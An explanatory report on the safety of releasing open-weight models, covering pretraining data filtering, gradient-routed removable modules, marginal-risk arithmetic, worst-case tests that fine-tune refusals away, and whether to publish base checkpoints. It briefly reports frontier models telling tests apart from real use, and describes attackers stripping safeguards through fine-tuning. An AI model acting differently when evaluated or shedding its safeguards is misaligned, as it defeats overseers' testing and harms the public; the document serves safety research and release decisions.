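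The filter offered little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The team points out that someone with a search tool could read the same material without the model's help. This is more reassuring for a single abstract than for a project that needs hundreds of papers.

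These models are closely comparable to Steerling-8B because they are base models of similar size. They were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly. The result is good evidence about small base models, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a much stronger one.

### Why other filters achieved less

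Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that did nearly as well. Filtering reduced the score on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose.

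Having Claude 3.5 Sonnet double-check the smaller model's choices made things worse, and the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazard questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages. They didn't test whether the filtered model resisted later fine-tuning.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was more discouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it hadn't cut in this way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

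One likely reason is that OpenAI only halved those datasets. A fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty after random halving, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison was also less sensitive than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models that differed only in their data. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and other differences between them could hide a modest effect. Strong reasoning may also let a model work out some of what it never read.

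It is hard to say more than this because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Some developers also filter for other things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and unneeded personal data from a new model's corpus, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

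Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or to go along with a bad request.

To shape a model's tendencies, some researchers rewrite the training text or add to it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a method for rewriting harmful passages, for instance as a parent explaining to a child why an idea is sensitive. The rewriting deliberately keeps the original ideas, so it may teach the model a better attitude toward them but isn't meant to keep it from learning them. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked versions of a filtered model from that project, it wasn't consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered models. *Alignment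 Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic documents to the ordinary training mix to give a model better tendencies before post-training, with little loss of general ability.

### Finer filters and stronger suppression

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams.

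Those ratios describe the model as released and don't show how much work an attacker would need to do. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that directly, also using medicine. They removed the fifth of their corpus most related to medicine, then used some of the removed text at every fiftieth pretraining step to push the model towards worse predictions. They measured how much text from PubMed, a medical research archive, each model of about 1 billion parameters had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

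| Defence | PubMed tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The attack took about 20 times longer against suppression than against document filtering alone. Suppression caused almost no loss on general text, but it made the model noticeably worse at biology. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

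The 100,000 tokens in the first row, about the length of a novel, are startlingly few next to the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from how each paper measures recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned its medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model could match it at predicting research articles after a little training on their style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, where style doesn't help much. A claim that a filter resists a given number of tokens means little unless the developer says what the attacker was trying to recover.

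### Confining knowledge to parts that can be withheld

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data withholds it from every user, including virologists who need it. Training a second version with that knowledge would mean paying for pretraining again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to store chosen knowledge in a separate part of the network during a single training run, so that the developer can delete that part before publishing the weights.

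Gradient routing controls which weights each batch of training text can change. A gradient is the set of corrections that training calculates from a batch. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), text labelled as biology changes only a small set of reserved weights. Text labelled as something else trains the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

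Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about as many as after filtering (85 to 92 million) and far more than after ordinary unlearning (13 million). The method's advantage over filtering is that it copes better with bad labels, because once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too.

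*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a transformer. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Deleting different combinations of the four gives 16 versions of the model from a single training run. The versions they tested came close to models trained on filtered data.

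To measure what was left after deletion, Roland and colleagues calculated how far through ordinary training a model would predict the removed subject as well as the model being tested. When only half of the training text had labels, the figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering (lower means better removal). Even the lower figure is high partly because much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size rose from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. However, the attacker in this study had only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

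Until October 2026, the largest gradient-routing experiment used a model with 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) then reported runs with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. Those runs confined behaviour that models pick up after pretraining, so they don't show that the method can confine pretraining knowledge at those sizes. Anthropic, two of whose researchers worked on GRAM, says it hasn't tested the method at the scale of its leading models or used it in any version of Claude. Nobody yet knows whether post-training would weaken the separation between the confined knowledge and the rest of the model.

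Steerling-8B also has something called a module, and its training also used labelled text, but the labels do a different job.

| | GRAM's modules | Steerling-8B's concept module |
|---|---|---|
| What a label controls in training | Which weights the text can change | Which concepts should be active |
| Where the knowledge is | Largely in the matching module | Throughout the transformer |
| What happens if someone deletes the module | The model gets much worse at that subject | Ordinary output stays the same |
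| What the developer can withhold | The knowledge | The labels and steering tools |

Leaving the virology labels out of a Steerling release would make virology harder to find in the model without making the model worse at it. But during pretraining, a developer could use tags like Guide Labs' to decide which chunks of text to filter out or send to a removable module through gradient routing. The tags are noisy, which favours gradient routing because it tolerates missing labels better than filtering does.

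### Entangled skills, search tools and missing expertise

Some dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. Finding a security flaw to exploit it takes much the same understanding of code as finding it to fix it, so a filter broad enough to remove hacking ability might also remove much of a model's programming ability. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem for filtering. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't solve it. Roland and colleagues trained that module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted other such papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

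A capable model may also reconstruct what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from bits of French in English documents. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could similarly emerge from text that a filter had approved, and no theory predicts when this would happen. The evidence on scale is mixed. Larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones in the missing subject, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at about 1 billion. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a LessWrong post that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve, and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution.

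Filtering out dangerous knowledge helps less when a model can search for it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, and Wallace and colleagues say that browsing had substantially raised scores on biological risk tests in the company's earlier work. An 8-billion-parameter base model is much worse at planning a search and combining the results, so filtering should stay effective for longer, though someone can still supply the missing knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt.

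Filtering also has drawbacks for honest users. Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes gave fluent but false medical answers, including one that linked dry lips to cancer. Refusal training can help. After it, models trained with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing much else. A base model hasn't had that training, so its developer needs to state clearly which subjects were filtered out.

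Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also makes it less useful to defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists vulnerability research and responding to cyberattacks among the benefits of open weights, and both draw on knowledge of attacks. Knowledge that helps people make vaccines likewise overlaps with knowledge that helps them make weapons. A laboratory with good data could train the missing subject back in, but an attacker with the same data could use the same method.

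*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the filters used to remove hazardous biology from pretraining data can remove historical events or political viewpoints just as easily. If a developer publishes the filtered corpus, other companies may train on it and inherit the gaps without knowing. Publishing the filter's topics and thresholds, along with the number of documents removed, would help outsiders notice the gaps without requiring the developer to release the dangerous text.

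With removable modules, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and give only vetted laboratories access to it. The developer would have to keep the module on its own servers, because a laboratory that received the file could copy it.

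## Estimating how much risk a release adds

Filtering and removable modules reduce what a published model can do for an attacker, but how much that helps depends on what else the attacker could use. Withholding a weak model does not prevent harm if attackers can already download a stronger one for free. A release's marginal risk is the amount by which it changes the total harm.

### Harm with the release and harm without it

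Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge open releases this way, relative to closed models and other existing technologies.

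Estimating what would happen without the release is the hard part. Suppose 100 criminals attempt a certain cyberattack each year, 12% of them succeed with the new model, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm with the release is then $12 million a year. The table shows the added harm after subtracting each of three invented baselines from that figure.

| What the criminals would use otherwise | Success rate | Expected harm without the release | Marginal risk |
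|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and manuals | 5% | $5 million | $7 million |
| A closed model that refuses many of their requests | 8% | $8 million | $4 million |
| The best open-weight model already published | 11% | $11 million | $1 million |

The same release adds seven times as much risk in the first row as in the last. The last row applies if the criminals can run the best published model, since they would choose whatever works best. If that model needs hardware they can't afford, one of the higher figures is more accurate.

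The baseline also changes with time. If a rival will publish an equally good model in six months anyway, the release adds $1 million of harm a year for only those six months. Marginal risk can also be negative. If software companies use the new model to fix flaws before criminals find them, and the success rate falls to 10%, the release prevents $1 million of harm a year.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real release, so developers usually compare test scores. Citing Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons can mislead unless everyone uses the same baseline, which is often hard to establish.

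### Small increases that add up

Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the success rate by one percentage point, starting from 5%. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of $1 million a year, because its baseline includes the earlier releases, but together they triple the expected harm from $5 million to $15 million a year. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 report. Wallace and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's risk tests on gpt-oss, also warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any one release causing a clear jump. They advise developers to look at absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

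Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and check whether it has changed when they should stop publishing. In the example, a review could limit the total to $12 million a year, whatever each model adds. The eighth release would then fail, although it adds no more than the seventh did.

A review can't undo the release of the first seven models, and the eighth developer may object that a competitor will publish anyway. A public body that tracks every developer's models would be better placed to run the review than any one company, though it would need some power to act on the result.

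### Testing the strongest version others could make

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that attackers will use a modified version. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat OpenAI's expert baseline of about 20%. A worst-case test therefore assesses the most dangerous version other people could plausibly make.

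Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. OpenAI then took the attacker's role and applied its own training methods to that model, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. It trained one copy to stop refusing requests and others to do as well as possible at biology or hacking tasks.

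OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the test. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. To answer them, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals.

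| Biology test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

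In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it got hints, and the extra training made no clear difference on professional-level hacking puzzles. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

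The test's omissions bias the result in different directions. OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that had extra training and tools with ordinary versions of rival open-weight models, which probably overstates the marginal risk. But the training data was small and patchy, the tools were simple, and OpenAI didn't try restoring the biology text it had filtered out of pretraining, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and none measured how easy the model is to adapt or run, which also affects how many people can misuse it.

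In 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in three ways, described in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It ran its own evaluations of dangerous knowledge, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It paired the harmful requests with similar but harmless ones, which Guide Labs' safety test did not do. Four outside organisations tested the models before release: Scale AI on general misuse, Handshake AI on vulnerable users, FAR.AI on weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research on scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous abilities on them.

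Thinking Machines found that even the compliant versions were comparable to existing open-weight models and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Its outside testing covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but the post doesn't name the comparison models or give scores, so readers can't tell how close the result was.

In addition, the fine-tuning described in the post only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at dangerous subjects. Most of OpenAI's gains in biology came from removing refusals and from training the model to use a web browser, so a test that only removes refusals could considerably underestimate the worst case. Thinking Machines also doesn't describe the attacker it had in mind. Zhang suggests that developers specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure,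 money and time.

### The gap between open and closed models

Both tests compared a model with whatever else was available at the time, and such comparisons go out of date quickly. How far open models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon a dangerous ability will become available without a company's safeguards.

Raschka (2026) gives the latest figures for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which looks for the first public closed model to match each open one on a combined index of benchmarks. For cyber ability, Barry reports an index from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests cyber ability by running models through simulated attacks on computer networks. Its latest result is in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

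| Measure | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka, December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka, December 2026) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cyber index (Barry, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI, December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5 in June to the open weights in November |

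The best open-weight models are about three months behind in general ability and about five to seven months behind in cyber. The general gap hasn't changed much in the past year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found an average of four between January and May 2026. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

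These figures depend on which tests are used. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the public benchmarks, in which case those benchmarks understate the real gap. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

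AISI reports that open-weight models have become more capable while the gap between their cyber ability and that of frontier models has broadly held. This is the cumulative problem from the invented example. A developer can stay five months behind the frontier and still release a more dangerous model each time.

An open-weight release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheaper, even if the model scores no higher than others. In AISI's July tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

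### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues try to turn these considerations into a procedure. Their November 2026 framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. It asks a developer to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
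- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless users.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together add more risk than the fourth can offset. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year if software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

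The first three dimensions are also why Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open weights. A published model can run anywhere, and it reaches hobbyists and well-funded groups on the same day. The hobbyists don't need the skill to remove safeguards because a more capable group can remove them and share the result.

Suppose harm becomes unacceptable when attackers can get the equivalent of 70 points on a test of dangerous ability. A company could still offer a closed model that scores 75 without safeguards if its filters and monitoring limit users to the equivalent of 50. An open-weight model that scores 60 as released but 72 after hostile fine-tuning would exceed the threshold.

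The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restricts or stages access |
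| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspends the release |

For a closed model in the yellow zone, a developer can check users' identities and filter their requests. Publishing the weights gives up both measures, so in practice a yellow rating means not publishing them freely yet.

The framework's zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

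Z.AI has a commercial interest in where the boundaries fall, since it sells open-weight models. The framework asks for lower thresholds and worst-case tests, so it isn't obviously lenient, but loose boundaries leave a seller a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release, in which vetted security partners tested the model before the company published the weights. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Z.AI may still have made the right decision, but an outside reviewer should judge that.

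### Evaluation in proportion to risk

A test like OpenAI's is expensive, and requiring one for every small model would stop many harmless releases. Tse and colleagues scale the testing to how a model compares with the most capable closed models. Models that surpass them get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Models level with them get standardised tests, and those well below them get a simplified evaluation.

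In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that current evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They set four criteria for proportional evaluation and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria and most met none, so the usual problem so far is too little testing of open weights.

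*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should require an evaluation only if it is informative enough to be worth requiring, and should prefer a less burdensome one if it would be equally effective. For regulators to make that choice, researchers would need to record how much effort each evaluation takes as well as its results.

A model's distance from the frontier is a convenient guide to how much testing it needs, but it is unreliable on its own. If closed models suddenly improve, an open-weight model falls further behind but is no less dangerous. A developer also needs an absolute threshold, such as the ability to complete a simulated attack, that triggers full testing however far ahead the best closed models are.

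### Steerling-8B as released

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for models near the frontier, which Steerling-8B isn't, but the four dimensions still apply. Anyone with a high-end gaming card can run the model, so its deployment environment is unrestricted and every kind of attacker can use it. Its limited abilities keep the risk low, since it scores lower on benchmarks than Llama 3 8B, which people could already download.

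Dombrowski and colleagues' formula, compliance × accuracy, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. With its safeguards removed, it might comply with 95% of requests, for a score of 0.95 × 0.705 = 0.67. Even if steering made Steerling-8B comply with every request, it would have to answer 67% of the questions correctly to match that score, which is unlikely because its general knowledge is weaker.

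The real baseline is higher still. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models of a given time within a year. If that has held, someone with such a card can now run a model about as good as the best of late 2025, and would have little reason to choose Steerling-8B for anything that requires knowledge or reasoning.

On this evidence, Steerling-8B belongs in the green zone. A proportionate evaluation could be small. Evaluators would ask the model a standard set of hazard questions, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with concepts amplified, and compare the results with those for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. If amplification adds little, a multimillion-dollar attack simulation would waste a small company's money.

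The green rating covers only the base model Guide Labs published in February. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training, tools or form of release. Publishing the instruction-tuned version would be such a change, since that version is better at following requests of every kind.

### A frontier model built the same way

Madsen and colleagues found that the performance lost by adding the concept module didn't grow with scale in their small models. They estimate that the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. If the finding holds at that scale, a leading developer could add the same controls with little loss of performance. Steerling-8B is low-risk because it is weak, which a frontier model with the same controls would not be.

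Suppose a developer gave a concept module to a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 and then published the weights. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking of public closed models on 3 December with a score of 368, while the best open-weight model scored 337. In the invented cybercrime example, the new model might raise the success rate from 11% to 20%, adding $9 million of harm a year. If other open-weight developers would have caught up in six months, the release would add about $4.5 million of harm in total. This estimate could be too low, because rivals could build on the published weights and reach the next level sooner.

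Worst-case tests would also be less reassuring at this level. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out, despite extensive testing, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues' finding that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Concept labels might help if a model had a reliable concept for being tested, because evaluators could then see when that concept was active and suppress it. Nobody has shown that Steerling's method can do this.

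The developer would need a separate estimate for the controls, because it could publish the weights without the concept names and steering tools. Suppose the success rate were 20% with the weights alone and 21% with both the weights and the controls. Publishing the controls would then add $1 million a year to the $9 million from the weights. If the concept names helped defenders more than attackers and the rate fell to 19%, publishing the controls would instead save $1 million a year. In both cases most of the risk comes from the model's abilities, so a developer couldn't justify publishing a frontier model just by showing that its controls do more good than harm.

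## Deciding whether to release the base checkpoint

A developer that finds the added risk acceptable still has to choose whether to publish the weights of the base model, the post-trained model or both. Anyone who downloads a post-trained model can train its refusals away, so it isn't clear that withholding the base model protects anyone, even though a base model has never learned to refuse anything.

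### More than one kind of base

In January 2026 the American company Arcee AI released Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, and published two base checkpoints from the same training run. Trinity-Large-Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. Arcee saved Trinity-Large-TrueBase at 10 trillion tokens, before adding any instruction data (text in which someone sets a task and gets an answer) and before annealing, the stage when training changes the weights less and less. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most models released as "base" have already been trained on some instruction data.

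Steerling-8B's final training phase used 150 billion tokens, of which 6.4 billion came from FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Guide Labs published the weights from the end of that phase, which are much more capable than those from its start. Madsen and colleagues report that the phase, which followed training on data with little maths, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 14.0% to 44.4%. A developer can therefore choose between base checkpoints with quite different abilities, and should say which one it has published.

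### What developers have done

Developers that publish everything usually include the base checkpoint. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from every major stage of training so that others could reproduce, audit and extend the work. The openness also has a commercial purpose, because the developers trained the model entirely on AMD's chips and want people to develop models on AMD hardware.

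OpenAI published only post-trained versions of gpt-oss. In his Interconnects newsletter post *gpt-oss*, Lambert called this predictable but a substantial loss for researchers, who would keep relying almost entirely on Alibaba's Qwen for small base models.

| Model | Base checkpoint | Post-trained weights | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Public | Public | Part of a fully open release |
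| Instella-MoE (2026) | Public | Public | Others can reproduce, audit and extend each stage |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI, 2026) | Two public | Public | Researchers get a baseline without instruction data |
| Steerling-8B (Guide Labs, 2026) | Public | Hosted, by invitation | Research and evaluation |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Withheld | Public | None known |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Public for some models | Public | None known |
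| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, 2026) | Unclear | Public | None known |

OpenAI may have withheld its base models for safety, but it also had a business reason, since a rival could post-train them into a competing product. Guide Labs may have released its base model first simply because it was ready first. In February 2026 it said "Stay tuned" to people who wanted an instruction-tuned version.

### What people gain from a published base

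A base checkpoint gives researchers a starting point for studying what post-training changes, as in Naboulsi's work on invented citations. TrueBase has seen no instruction data, but comparing it with Trinity-Large-Preview, the lightly post-trained chat version, would mix the effects of post-training with those of training on 7 trillion more tokens. Arcee also published the finished base, so researchers can measure the step from TrueBase to the finished base and the step from the finished base to Preview separately. The first step still combines the effects of extra text, instruction data and annealing.

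Developers also use each other's base models to judge their own pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares its base models with those of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and several others, and finds that its 32-billion-parameter model scores within a few points of strong open-weight models on maths and code. Madsen and colleagues did the same for Steerling-8B. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for gpt-oss, because the released model's scores reflect both pretraining and post-training.

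A second benefit is that companies can avoid the developer's choices about how a model should behave. VentureBeat, covering Trinity's release, argued that companies in heavily regulated industries could audit TrueBase and train it to their own requirements without inheriting a chat model's biases and habits. But a base model isn't neutral. Trinity's training data included over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it made by automatically rewriting web pages. A bank that starts from TrueBase avoids Arcee's decisions about tone and refusals, but it inherits decisions about which pages to include and how to rewrite them.

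Finally, a base model may be easier to adapt to tasks that don't look like a conversation. A commenter on *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a LessWrong post, found that gpt-oss produced gibberish or chatbot-style text when the prompt looked like an ordinary document without the model's usual chat markers. The commenter expected this to make fine-tuning difficult, which is plausible, though one person's trials are weak evidence. Someone who wants a model to complete medical notes, for example, doesn't need a chat format and may have to train it away first.

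How much researchers benefit also depends on a model's design. Lambert thought the gpt-oss models would be awkward for them anyway, because the weights are stored at low precision and the models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Lambert thought the most useful base models have 1 to 7 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. Steerling-8B is only slightly above that size range.

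### The objections

The plainest objection is that a base model doesn't refuse, as Steerling-8B's 80% rate of harmful answers shows.

Another objection is that a base model gives harmful projects a cheap starting point. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) consider small groups that already want to carry out an attack. What these groups hope to gain doesn't depend on AI, but a model fine-tuned to coach them could make an attack easier, so more of them would find it worthwhile. Cheap fine-tuning also helps defenders. Chan and colleagues judge that attackers benefit more, though they are substantially uncertain about how this balance changes as models improve.

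They also worry about oversight. People can combine models fine-tuned from the same base, such as one trained on a language and another trained on a task, to get a model with both abilities. If thousands of people do this, nobody can test every result.

Skipping pretraining saves a lot of money and time. Arcee spent $20 million in six months on four models, and pretraining the largest took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newest chips. But someone who downloads the post-trained Trinity saves as much as someone who downloads the base checkpoint, and can fine-tune and combine that version too. Chan and colleagues' argument is about downloadable weights in general, so it supports withholding both versions of a dangerous model but gives little reason to publish one and withhold the other.

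The strongest objection to releasing a base model in particular is that ordinary users who download it expecting a chatbot may get abuse, invented facts or dangerous instructions in reply to an innocent question. A clear label helps, as does publishing a post-trained version alongside it for people who want a chatbot. Neither helps the customers of a business that builds the base model into a product, because they never see the label or choose the model.

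Guide Labs labels Steerling-8B as a base model but hasn't released a downloadable chat version alongside it. It is also hard to say how much safer the chat version would be. Guide Labs trained that version on the instruction data that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, aiming to make it follow instructions while keeping its concepts interpretable. Madsen and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths but didn't report how often it refuses harmful requests.

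### Whom withholding the base protects

If a developer has already published post-trained weights and then adds the base, an attacker who wants a capable assistant would usually still prefer the post-trained model, because it already follows instructions, unlike the base, and its refusals are easy to remove. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, starting from the base did not consistently make tampering easier. OpenAI didn't rely on withholding the base to prevent misuse of gpt-oss, since it tested deliberately modified copies of the model before deciding to publish it.

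VentureBeat (2025) reports that within two weeks of the gpt-oss release, a researcher had produced a base-like version of gpt-oss-20b that approximates the original base model's outputs but not its weights. This may be good enough for someone who wants unfiltered text, but a scientist measuring what post-training changed needs the original. Withholding the base therefore hinders researchers more than it hinders people who want to misuse the model.

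Publishing the base would add real risk in one situation, where post-training had removed dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that attackers couldn't recover it, because the base would still contain that knowledge. Unlearning methods can't do this yet. A developer with a method that could should keep the base private, or filter the pretraining data so that neither version has the knowledge.

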